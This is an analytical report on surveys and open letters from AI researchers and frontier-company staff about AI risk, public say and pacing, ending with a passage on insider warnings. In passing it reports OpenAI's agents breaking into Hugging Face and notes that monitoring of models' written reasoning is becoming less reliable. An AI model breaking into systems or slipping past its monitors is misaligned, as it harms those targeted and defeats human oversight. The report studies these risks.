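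The two surveys differ on whether researchers or the public are stricter about permission. In the British poll that the UCL team used for comparison, 37% of the public wanted explicit permission, a lower share than among researchers. But 25% of the public said they didn't know, compared with 5% of researchers. The poll also dates from 2023, and people may have formed firmer views by 2025, after artists and authors had taken AI companies to court. Loakman and Lin recruited on Reddit, which may have attracted people who already felt strongly.

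Both surveys suggest that most researchers think outsiders should have some control over what goes into a model. But this control is closer to a property right than to a vote. A novelist who refuses to let a company use her books decides what happens to them, but has no influence over whether the company builds the model.

A majority of UCL respondents also agreed that the technology industry plays too big a role in setting priorities for AI research. They may have wanted more influence for the public, or for universities, where most of them worked.

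### Control, regulation and whose views count

In 2024, Pew put the same questions to 5,410 American adults and to AI experts, a broader group than AI practitioners, so the two groups' answers can be compared.

| View | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Want more control over how AI is used in their lives | 57% | 55% |
| Worry more about too little government regulation than too much | 56% | about 60% |
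| Have little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively | 53% | 62% |
| Have little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |

Pew Research Center presents these results as common ground between the two groups, and the figures are close. But none of the expert figures reaches two-thirds, and none of the questions is directly about participation. A button that turns off a chatbot can give people more control over AI in their own lives without giving them a say in what companies develop. The question about regulation is closer to policy, but someone can want stricter rules and be happy for officials to write them without consulting anyone.

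Among experts at colleges and universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies to act responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. The two groups had similar confidence in the government. A survey with more experts from private companies would probably have found less distrust of companies, and perhaps less support for outside control.

Pew also asked experts how well the people who design AI take different groups' perspectives into account, and many evidently think designers neglect large parts of the public. Three-quarters thought designers considered men's views at least somewhat well, but only 44% said the same about women's. About three-quarters thought designers considered White adults' views well, half said so for Asian adults, and fewer said so for Black and Hispanic adults.

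This is one of the few survey results about upstream decisions, though it covers only how well designers do now, not what they should change. Possible remedies include consulting more people and hiring them. In a follow-up interview, a Hispanic expert said there were no African Americans in the department and wanted to bring them in so that they would have "a seat at the table". A more varied workforce might notice problems that the current one misses, but people who work in AI would still make the decisions.

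### Whom researchers trusted instead

More than half of Pew's experts had little confidence in the government, and more than half had little confidence in companies. An older survey gives some idea of whom researchers would prefer. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang et al., 2021) reports a 2019 survey of 524 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Respondents had high trust in international and scientific organisations to shape AI in the public interest, moderate trust in most Western technology companies, and little trust in Facebook, Chinese technology companies or national militaries.

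These answers predate ChatGPT, and some of the companies have changed greatly since then. But the answers resemble the UCL respondents' view that computer scientists understand the risks best. In both surveys, researchers looked to experts to deal with the risks of AI. Scientific organisations answer mainly to their members, and international organisations answer mainly to governments. A researcher could trust both to act in the public interest without thinking that the public needs to take part.

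## How far can surveys show what the whole field thinks?

Most AI researchers invited to take a survey don't respond, so non-response bias could be large. The results also depend on the survey's timing, the wording of its questions and how the answers are sorted.

### The people who didn't answer

O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL reported a response rate of 7.6%, which counts all 7,595 people who started their questionnaire. The rate is 5.3% counting only the 5,318 who finished it, and 4.3% counting only the 4,260 whose answers the team analysed. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, prefers the 4.3% figure in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a reply to critics of her own work, and points out that the UCL team left out a fifth of the completed questionnaires.

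In a smaller survey, Field emailed 1,090 people and 111 answered. If 77% of the 111 thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, that is about 85 people. The share of everyone invited who hold this view could then be anywhere from 8%, if the other 979 all disagree, to 98%, if they all agree. Narrowing that range requires some assumption about the people who didn't answer.

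A bigger sample doesn't solve this problem. With 3,718 written answers, chance alone would move the UCL survey's 3.4% for existential risk by only about 0.6 percentage points either way. But that margin applies only to the sort of people who answer surveys, not to the 95% or so who didn't answer this one.

The simplest assumption is that respondents and nonrespondents hold the same views, which would leave Field's result at 77%, give or take about eight points. A more cautious assumption is that the two groups differ by no more than 20 points, so between 57% and 97% of nonrespondents would agree. The share among everyone invited would then be between 59% and 95%, which is certainly a majority but perhaps not two-thirds.

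It may be more natural to ask how much more often concerned researchers would have to reply than unconcerned ones to skew a survey's result. Suppose a field has 600 researchers who are concerned about AI and 400 who aren't. If 10% of the first group and 5% of the second reply, the survey will get 60 concerned answers and 20 unconcerned ones. It will report that 75% are concerned, when the true figure is 60%. The table applies the same reasoning to some of the surveys' main results.

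| View | Reported share | True share if people with this view were 1.5 times as likely to answer | True share if they were twice as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI spreading false information deserves substantial or extreme concern (Grace and colleagues) | 86% | 80% | 75% |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (Field) | 77% | 69% | 63% |
| Society should give AI safety research more priority (Grace and colleagues) | 70% | 61% | 54% |
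| An extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, has at least a 10% chance (Grace and colleagues) | 38% | 29% | 23% |

In both cases, concern about false information stays well above two-thirds, while support for more safety research falls below two-thirds but remains a majority. If unconcerned researchers were more likely to respond, all the true shares would be higher than the reported ones.

### How AI Impacts checked for bias

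Field's consent form told people that the survey was about AI safety, and Field warns that those already interested in the subject may have been more likely to respond. The fellowship programme that supplied most of the safety researchers also funded the work.

Grace's team revealed less about its topic when inviting people, describing it only as "the future of AI progress". In 2023 it wrote to every author it could reach from its six venues, about 20,000 people. It offered payment, typically $50, and sent several reminders. About 15% took part. AI Impacts cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but rates near 10% were normal for surveys that invited this many people.

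Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, and some of them may have disliked what they saw. But even if everyone in that 15% would have given an extremely bad outcome less than a 10% chance, the share giving it 10% or more would fall only from 38% to about 32%. The larger uncertainty is about the roughly four in five invited researchers who never looked at the questions.

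AI Impacts compared some of those who answered with those who didn't. Women took part at about two-thirds of the overall rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. People who had been undergraduates in Asia also took part less often but gave higher estimates of the risk of extinction or disempowerment, so including more of them would probably have made the results more worrying.

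The team's best check was to ask how much thought respondents had given to the social effects of machines smarter than humans. People who have barely considered the subject are unlikely to spend 15 minutes on a questionnaire because of it. Yet respondents who had thought about it only a little or very little gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance of extinction or a similar disaster, the same as respondents overall.

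This makes it unlikely that the 5% median came from a small group of worried enthusiasts. It is weaker evidence about the researchers who ignored the email, some of whom may have paid no attention to the topic because they find it silly. The median is also sensitive to small differences in response rates. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. If researchers with that view were just 1.4 times as likely to answer as others, the median for the whole field would be below 5%, though even 3% would hardly be reassuring.

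### How wording changes the answers

The 2047 forecast in the 2023 survey was for machines outperforming people at every *task*. When the team asked other respondents about every *occupation*, the forecast was 2116. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so the 69-year gap makes little sense. Grace and colleagues don't know what caused it. They had first asked the second group about particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and perhaps thinking about specific jobs makes full automation seem further away.

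The forecasts also depended on how the question was asked. Respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years expected an even chance of machines beating people at every task in 17 years. Those who were given years and asked for probabilities expected it in 34 years.

Estimates of small probabilities may be especially unreliable. Grace and colleagues describe a study in which college graduates gave estimates of AI's existential risk that differed by a factor of nearly a million. The estimates were far lower when people first saw the odds of some rare events, such as being killed by lightning. If AI researchers are like those graduates, many who wrote "5%" might have given a tiny fraction of 1% after seeing such examples.

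Grace thinks this is unlikely. AI Impacts argues that a researcher who wanted to express a minute chance in whole numbers would write 0 or 1 rather than 5. Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave estimates similar to or slightly higher than those of other respondents. If the numbers were a slip, one would expect more thought to lower them. Four differently worded questions about extinction-level outcomes all had medians of 5% or 10%. A separate survey of machine-learning researchers in 2019 had a median of 2% for an extremely bad outcome, which is lower but of the same order of magnitude.

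It is also unclear which disaster respondents had in mind. Three of the four questions covered severe disempowerment as well as extinction, and AI Impacts acknowledges that it can't tell how much of the 5% was for literal extinction. Some respondents wrote about other outcomes. The headlines about AI wiping out humanity were therefore more specific than the answers.

### Is it 3% or 40%?

People on opposite sides of the debate can each cite a survey result that suits them. Only 3.4% of UCL respondents named existential risk as their greatest worry, but between 38% and 51% of AI Impacts respondents gave an extinction-level outcome at least a 10% chance.

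Both results can easily be true, since the UCL question allowed only one worry. A homeowner might think there is a 10% chance that a flood will one day ruin the house, and still name the mortgage as their biggest worry about it. Similarly, a respondent could worry more about a harm that is already happening than about an unlikely one decades away. AI Impacts asked for a probability, which people can give without worrying much.

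So the 3.4% doesn't measure how many researchers take extinction seriously, and the 38% doesn't measure how many are deeply worried about it. O'Donovan and colleagues infer from the 3.4% that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than potential superintelligence, but a question about one worry isn't enough to support that conclusion.

The 3.4% also depends on how the team sorted the answers. Adding the four related categories (alignment and control, advanced AI, safety, and disempowerment) would raise it to at most 12%. But the share of people who named at least one of the five could be as low as 4%, because an answer could go into as many as three categories, and the shares for the whole list add up to about 137%.

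Some of the boundaries between categories are debatable. One respondent feared the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI systems become more capable, which the UCL team categorized as disempowerment. AI Impacts would have grouped the same outcome with extinction if it were severe and permanent. A few of the people who named malicious use may also have been thinking of engineered pandemics.

Even the most generous count of the five categories is far below 38%, so most of the gap must have another cause. The obvious explanation is that researchers chose a worry in one survey and estimated a probability in the other. The two teams also surveyed different groups of researchers, which may explain some of the gap.

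### Do the questions invite alarm?

Several researchers told Scientific American that the AI Impacts survey was biased towards alarm. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, declined to take part after reading the questions. He objected that many were written from the perspective of people who already fear extinction, and that some asked respondents to assume that machines will be able to outperform people at every task. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it because the questions on extinction didn't specify how AI would cause it.

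O'Donovan and colleagues make the related criticism that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as oracles, hides how uncertain they are and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. They also note that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. Others have pointed to its funders, several of which support effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has made AI one of its main concerns.

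Grace answers that people had often assumed nobody in AI was worried about extinction, and that somebody should find out whether this was true. She told Scientific American that at least one survey should include the question, though it shouldn't be the only one researchers are asked. She doesn't regard the forecasts as reliable, but in AI Impacts' reply she adds that governments rely on guesses about the future whenever they decide whether to regulate a technology, so they may as well know what researchers guess. Money for this work has been easy to find, and she thinks it would be odd to spend about $100,000 on payments that reduce bias in order to please funders who wanted biased results.

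Dietterich's point about assumptions is correct for one of the four questions. If a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that such machines will ever exist, and a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome if they do, the overall risk is 1%. But the three questions that asked directly about extinction or disempowerment contained no such assumption, and their median answers were no lower.

The survey also gave respondents plenty of chances to express scepticism about AI risks, and many did. It asked about misinformation, inequality and biased hiring as well as extinction, and half of the respondents saw those everyday risks before any mention of extinction. When asked how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research, 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely".

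Dietterich's refusal raises a different problem for the survey, since he declined because of his opinions. If many others did the same, the results overstate concern. In 2024, AI Impacts invited people who had declined the survey to give their reasons. Only 12 did, and two of them disliked what such research might encourage, such as campaigns to slow AI down. Twelve replies are too few to estimate how common such refusals are, but they show that Dietterich was not the only person to decline for this kind of reason.

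### A corrected forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the LEAP panel, corrected one of its results in 2025. Its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, originally reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, in which AI would outcompete any human software engineer and find new cures for cancer, and a 28% chance of "slow" progress.

Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected to the choice of scenarios. Even in the slow scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots could load a dishwasher. Panellists could not choose a scenario with less progress. Bouchard argued that this could shift people's sense of what is normal, just as a menu whose cheapest wine costs £60 makes £80 seem reasonable.

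Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the LEAP report, replied that panellists were choosing the scenario that *best matched* their view, so anyone who expected even less progress could still choose "slow". He agreed that the report should have made this clear. Adding scenarios would also have lengthened a question that already ran to several pages. Some people had told the institute that the slow scenario had already happened, so the two sides disagreed about what AI could already do as well as what it would do later.

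A second, more serious problem was that the institute asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, then reported the answers as the probability of that scenario. Bouchard compared this to asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a certain volcano has erupted. The answer should be close to 0% or 100%, whatever the chance of an eruption.

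Worked examples in titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* show that the difference can be large. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. Her best forecast of the panel's vote is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. Reporting this as her probability of rapid progress would overstate the 23% by more than half.

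The institute asked its question in a roundabout way so that the forecasts could be scored. In 2030 people may still argue about whether progress was rapid, but anyone can count the panel's votes. By early December 2025 the institute had reworded the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. It maintained that its main findings were unaffected, and titotal accepted that the mistake involved only one question out of 18. But rewording the report doesn't correct the answers of anyone who misread the question. At least one panellist admitted misreading it, and nobody knows how many others did.

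### Old answers and missing people

Most of the large surveys, including those by AI Impacts, UCL and Pew, were done before the advances of 2026. The survey that Sandle reported in November 2026 is a rare exception. AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024, but when it replied to critics in late 2025, it still described the results as "coming soon".

In this field, a survey can go out of date before it closes. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a LEAP survey that opened on 20 April 2026. At that time, AI had an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert about an hour and a half. The median expert expected this task length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR, the organisation that runs the benchmark, added a result for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Only people who answered in the last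 few days could have taken that result into account.

In AI Impacts' surveys, the average estimated probability of extremely bad outcomes fell after ChatGPT came out, so newer surveys won't necessarily find more worry.

The surveys also omit or underrepresent some groups. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, told Scientific American that AI Impacts had ignored the main conferences on AI ethics, whose authors might have ranked the risks differently. She also suspected that senior people, who receive more email, were less likely to reply. O'Donovan and colleagues offered their questionnaire only in English, and 8% of the respondents who named a country worked in China, although it has many of the world's AI researchers.

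The most important gap in these surveys is their coverage of company staff. Fewer than 20 of Field's respondents worked in industry. AI Impacts found median estimates of at least 5% for extinction-level risk in both industry and academia, so the mix of the two groups may not matter much on that question. But none of these surveys reports the views of frontier company staff separately. O'Donovan and colleagues expect researchers to become harder to reach as more of the work moves into companies with reasons to keep it secret.

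About 980 people in the UCL sample worked in industry or the public sector. *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement rather than a survey, had more signatories than that from frontier companies alone.

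## What have AI scientists and company staff signed together?

Between March 2023 and July 2026, AI scientists and company staff signed four widely reported statements about advanced AI. All four treat the risks as serious. None explicitly calls for a public debate, though some come closer than others.

| Statement | Are the risks serious? | Should the public debate them? | Should the public have a say? | Which policy? |
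|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Yes | Not stated | Implied | Pause the largest training runs for six months |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Yes | Only in the preface | Not stated | None |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Yes | Implied | Yes | Prohibit superintelligence until two conditions hold |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Yes | Not stated | Not stated | Develop tools for pacing |

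### Two statements in 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on dangers from powerful technologies, published the pause letter about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. Signatories called on every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. They wanted the pause to be verifiable, though Fortune (2023) noted that the letter didn't explain how to verify it.

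The signatories also said that decisions about whether to risk losing control of civilisation "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". This is close to the participation claim, but a parliament could make such decisions without consulting citizens between elections. The signatories were objecting to company control more clearly than they were calling for a direct public say.

The Future of Life Institute counts 31,810 signatures on the letter. Anyone could sign, and the best-known names included Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, so the total is weak evidence of what AI practitioners think.

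The frontier companies didn't pause. Six months later Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian that many corporate leaders had privately wanted a pause but felt trapped by competition. If he is right, some leaders who didn't sign may still have agreed with the letter, though as its organiser he had reason to believe in hidden support. Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, credited the letter with starting a global debate about whether to halt such work, which it could have done without asking for one. He too was judging his own organisation's campaign.

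The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign the pause letter, but two months later they signed the one-sentence statement on extinction, perhaps because it contained no specific demands on their companies.

The Center for AI Safety explained in its preface that people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. It hoped to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared that concern, meaning that everybody would know it and know that everybody else did too. A researcher who privately fears extinction may keep quiet if she expects her colleagues to laugh, and seeing Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis among the signatories could change that expectation.

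This makes the preface the closest passage in the four texts to the claim that the risks of advanced AI warrant serious public debate. But it could be describing a discussion among experts, since the obstacle it mentions is reluctance to speak, and the people it is meant to count are "experts and public figures".

When the statement came out, CIO Dive reported that it had more than 300 signatories, none of them from Amazon or Hugging Face. The organisers sorted the names into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures". The second group includes a US congressman, a climate writer and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

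### Public support as a condition

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a much stronger demand. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably.

The second condition is the clearest claim in any of the joint statements that the public should have a say. Scientists could not lift the prohibition by themselves, even if they all agreed that superintelligence was safe. The public could still refuse, for example because people didn't want to lose their jobs or depend on machines they couldn't understand. When it announced the statement, the Future of Life Institute complained that companies were pursuing the technology without "broad public consent".

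But the statement doesn't define "strong public buy-in". A referendum, a vote in parliament and an opinion poll could all give different answers, and it is unclear whether one country's public could decide for the rest. A comment on plex's (2025) forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* cites a US poll in which only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. That suggests the United States was far from strong public buy-in, but it doesn't show how much support would be enough.

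The condition also implies some public debate, since people can hardly give meaningful support to something they have never discussed. But the statement doesn't explicitly require debate, and a government could commission a poll without encouraging any.

More than 50,000 people signed. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety, with five Nobel laureates, the two most cited scientists of all time, religious leaders, and politicians from left and right. Prince Harry also signed. This breadth shows that the worry isn't confined to specialists, but it makes the total poor evidence of what specialists think. The text combines a prohibition with two conditions for ending it, so the signatures don't show how many of the scientists cared about public support and how many mainly wanted the prohibition.

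### What *Pacing the Frontier* asks for

*Pacing the Frontier* is better evidence about practitioners because only employees of frontier companies could sign it. It appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

The signatories say that AI could bring a dramatically better future but that this isn't guaranteed. They report that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and they see a real risk that AI's capabilities will then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. They write that "industry, government, and society at large may need the option to buy time", but that no company or country wants to slow down alone and the tools for slowing down together don't exist. They therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

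*Pacing the Frontier* mentions "society at large" only as one of the groups that might need more time. The signatories suggest using that time to address emerging risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight, all of which specialists and officials could do in private. The signatories don't suggest that people also use the time to debate where AI is going.

Some news coverage made the request sound stronger than it was. The statement doesn't support ABC11's headline, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, described it more accurately as a request for the option to slow down later. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI,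 and Meta*, 2026). The blogger Zvi, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thinks most of them want AI to advance at least as fast as the statement's opponents want it to, and fear only a far more extreme acceleration.

The list had 1,134 names on launch day, 1,171 soon afterwards and, according to Willison, 1,324 later. It includes the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta and Thinking Machines, Anthropic's chief science officer and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Google's head of AI safety. Tyler Johnston, who runs a group that monitors AI companies, told Nolan that agreement among such bitter rivals was striking.

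Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond, according to a CNN report carried by ABC11. Zvi pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that xAI was the most obvious absence.

Some signatories went further than the text in their personal comments. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wanted democratic processes, not individual labs, to decide the pace of progress. He added that this is impossible unless the public and policymakers have the information they need, and asked for more openness about how companies train models and use them internally. William Li, also at OpenAI, wanted "the democratic engagement of international peoples" to steer AI. An anonymous Anthropic employee was terrified that people outside the companies still thought AI's capabilities might be marketing.

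These comments support the participation claim or something close to it, and Wolfe's also gives a good reason for the debate claim. But only 70 of the 1,134 launch-day signatories left a public comment, and most of those 70 wrote about racing, safety or international coordination.

### What share of the companies signed

These companies have thousands of employees, so a thousand signatures represent a minority of their staff. Zvi quotes a calculation by Andrew Trask, who compared the signatures as of the evening of 28 July with the number of people listing each employer on LinkedIn. By this measure, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, along with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's.

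LinkedIn gives only a rough headcount. It listed 5,567 employees at Anthropic, while Revelio Labs' *How many employees does Anthropic have?* (2026) estimated 4,747 in June, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) reported about 5,300 at the end of September. Those figures would put Anthropic's share at 10% to 12%.

The problem is larger for OpenAI. LinkedIn showed 10,473 employees, but TechSpot reported earlier in the year that OpenAI had about 4,500 and planned to reach roughly 8,000 by year's end. Those figures would put OpenAI's share between 4% and 8%. The percentage for Google DeepMind is also unreliable, because Trask counted signatures from across Google, including its cloud business, and Google is much larger than DeepMind.

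The right comparison might be with technical staff only, which would also require removing non-technical people from the signatures. The job titles on *Pacing the Frontier* include recruiter, account executive and content producer. Not all the signatories research or develop AI, though some news reports and papers call them scientists.

At least a tenth or so of Anthropic's staff were willing to back the statement, and the real figure could be anywhere above that. The share who signed is not far below the 15% response rate of AI Impacts' 2023 survey, but people who answered that survey could say they weren't worried, while a petition only records support.

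The evidence is stronger for senior scientists, since several of the most important ones signed. Worry about automated AI research seems to extend beyond junior staff and a few safety teams.

### Reasons to sign

Almost half of the launch-day signatures (533 of 1,134) came from Anthropic. Employees who signed there were agreeing with their chief executive, several co-founders and the company itself, so few would have risked their careers by signing. Some may have signed because everyone on their team had.

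The non-profits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI helped to organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Altman said OpenAI had also helped to shape its language, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported. OpenAI's 330 launch-day signatories were therefore supporting a text that their employer had helped to write. This makes their signatures weaker evidence of independent opinion, though it doesn't mean they were insincere.

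Each of the 62 signatures from Meta may be stronger evidence of the signer's own view, because Meta did not endorse the statement. But Meta staff could still see that the company's chief scientist had signed.

On launch day 267 people, almost a quarter of the total, signed anonymously. Anonymous signatures reduce the problem of peer pressure, since people can't impress a manager by signing if their names don't appear. Some may have wanted privacy. Others may have feared consequences at work, which would mean that the difficulty of speaking up that the Center for AI Safety described in 2023 remained.

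The people who signed the statement also didn't promise to do anything themselves, and the work would fall to a government. The slowdown was only a possibility. OpenAI's endorsement said the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". In 2023 it had similarly written that "at some point" independent review might be important before training future systems. EMSNow's *Open Letter from Technologists with Plea to Pause AI Training* reprints the pause letter's reply that this point had already come.

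### How much the signatories agree

Zvi supports the statement and says so many people could sign it because it separates preparing to slow down from slowing down, avoids the words "pause" and "slowdown", and doesn't spell out the worst dangers. He thinks a more explicit text would have attracted fewer signatures.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause extinction, disliked the result of that compromise. In comments quoted by Zvi, he suggested that ordinary readers would take "address emerging risks" to refer to the Hugging Face break-in, while many signatories meant machines that escape control and replace humanity. He compared the opening sentence to engineers introducing a bridge that might collapse by praising the commutes it could make possible.

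If Soares is right, the vague wording is a serious weakness, because people can't properly debate a danger if the experts hide how bad they think it is. But a vaguer text may reach people who would have stopped reading at the word "extinction", and the 2023 statement had already used that word.

The signatories endorsed the same wording, but their personal comments show that they disagreed widely. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google expected deliberate pacing to be extremely difficult and possibly harmful, but signed because he preferred a planned attempt to a panicked one. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wanted binding regulation immediately, while Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hoped any tools for governing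 AI would not be "expansive or excessive".

The signatories agree that the risk is serious and that it warrants preparation, which is a modest policy claim. They would probably disagree with one another about almost any actual law.

### Signatures as a message to rivals

A signature can matter even if it reveals little about the signer, because it adds to common knowledge. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, explained in his comment that coordination becomes possible once people in rival companies, and in China and the United States, can all see that the others want to slow down too.

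In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), the economists Fudenberg and Koh model when this could work. In their model, two profit-seeking firms each choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), while safety research advances at a fixed speed in between. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm stays at or below the level that safety research can handle. Above that level, a disaster could end both firms' profits for good, and the danger can grow as the gap widens.

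If the danger is low, the firms race, because they would lose more by slowing down than they would gain. If it is high enough, racing no longer makes sense for either firm, and they can keep a safe pace without a government forcing them to. In between, both racing and keeping a safe pace are stable, and which one happens can depend on what each firm expects the other to do.

A joint statement could help in that middle range by changing those expectations. The effect might be small, since the signatories made no commitments, and Amodei could reasonably doubt that a petition signed by OpenAI's staff would stop OpenAI from racing. The firms in the model also know how high the danger is, while real companies disagree about it.

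Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can temporarily hide their newest capabilities, because a firm can then build a lead before its rival reacts. This is a reason for companies to disclose what they have built. Disclosure to rivals and regulators might be enough for pacing, but the same information could also be made public, and Wolfe's comment explains why the public would need it.

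### A pledge to stop work

*Pacing the Frontier* would be more convincing if signing it had required a sacrifice. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a pledge that would require one. Employees would promise to stop improving AI models for at least a certain number of months, but only if enough employees at every frontier company made the same promise. They could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research.

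People would pledge under their real names, which the organisers would keep secret until the pledge reached its threshold. Until then, the public would see only a running total for each unnamed company. Because nobody would have to stop alone, the pledge would remove one of the main excuses for carrying on.

People who walked out could still lose their jobs, and foreign staff on H-1B visas would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor. A few hundred pledges might therefore be stronger evidence of alarm than 1,324 signatures. A low number would be harder to interpret, because some worried researchers might not be able to afford several months without pay, and others might think the stoppage would achieve nothing.

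The pledge would be difficult to trigger because every company would have to take part. If the threshold were 50 people per company, and everyone who signed *Pacing the Frontier* on launch day also took the pledge, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta would all reach the threshold. But the proposal also lists xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, and nobody would have to stop work until 50 people at each of those companies had joined.

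The author hoped the pledge would draw public attention even if it never took effect. People may assume the risks can't be very serious if the researchers who know most about them keep going to work. The author couldn't run the project, so they offered it to anyone who wanted to take it up. The first step would be a survey asking staff at frontier companies what they would be willing to sign.

### Does the agreement cross borders?

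*Pacing the Frontier* is a largely American document. It addresses the US government, and the four companies with the most signatories are American. An engineer at DeepSeek would have little reason to petition Washington and could get into trouble for it, so the list provides almost no evidence of what Chinese practitioners think.

The signatories disagree about China. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advance. Michael Thiessen of Google wanted to work with China on safety, noting that China had indicated it wanted to collaborate. Alex Zhao of OpenAI considered an arms race with China a much bigger threat than competition between American companies.

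Chinese scientists signed the extinction statement in 2023. The signatories at the top of the list include two from Tsinghua University, one from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and one from the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, writes that a plurality of leading AI figures in both countries signed. The list can't confirm that, because it doesn't record how many leading figures didn't sign. The four scientists worked in universities and research institutes, and staff at Chinese AI companies might have different views.

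Senior scientists and governance experts from China, North America and Europe have also reached agreement in person, at a series of meetings called the International Dialogues on AI Safety. After meeting in Beijing in March 2024, the participants published a list of "red lines" that AI should not cross. One rules out systems that can replicate or upgrade themselves unless people explicitly agree to it and take part. They raised this concern about automated AI research more than two years before *Pacing the Frontier*. But these are small gatherings of invited experts, so they are better evidence that some leading scientists share the concern than that researchers in China or the West want the public involved.

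Official reactions have been more hostile. In September 2026 Amodei published an essay that argued for a slowdown and said a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the United States and the world. Beijing dismissed the calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", according to TechRadar's feature *Pacing the Frontier*. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, warned that fearmongering and "malicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance.

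Guo was responding to company leaders' calls in September, not to the employees' July statement, which doesn't mention China. Guo appealed to global governance and didn't claim that AI was safe, so the Chinese government could object to Amodei's framing and still accept that the risks are serious. President Trump also rejected a slowdown, because he thought it would let China catch up.

A government spokesperson doesn't speak for a country's scientists, and no one has jointly surveyed Chinese and American AI experts. AI Impacts found higher risk estimates among researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia. This is a reason to doubt that only Western researchers are worried, though many of those Asian-educated researchers may have since moved to the West.

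## Do frontier companies and their staff speak and act as if they want an open debate?

Apart from joint statements, several prominent people at frontier companies warned about AI in their own words in 2026. They mostly asked governments and rival companies to act, and said less about the public. The companies disclosed some alarming incidents, but their executives also planned privately for a public revolt, and some of the industry's money funded campaigns against supporters of AI laws.

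### Warnings from inside the companies

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI published *An Alien Mind*, an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. He recalls that in mid-2023, after early results had convinced him that machines meaningfully smarter than people would arrive in his lifetime, he and a colleague spent a night at the office wondering "how to alert people to the significance of this".

The AI Downside's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Calls Its AI ‘An Alien Mind’* (2026) is blunt about how little OpenAI understands its own systems. It quotes the chief scientist, Pachocki, as judging that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He also conceded that reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works, one of OpenAI's main safety tools, is becoming less reliable.

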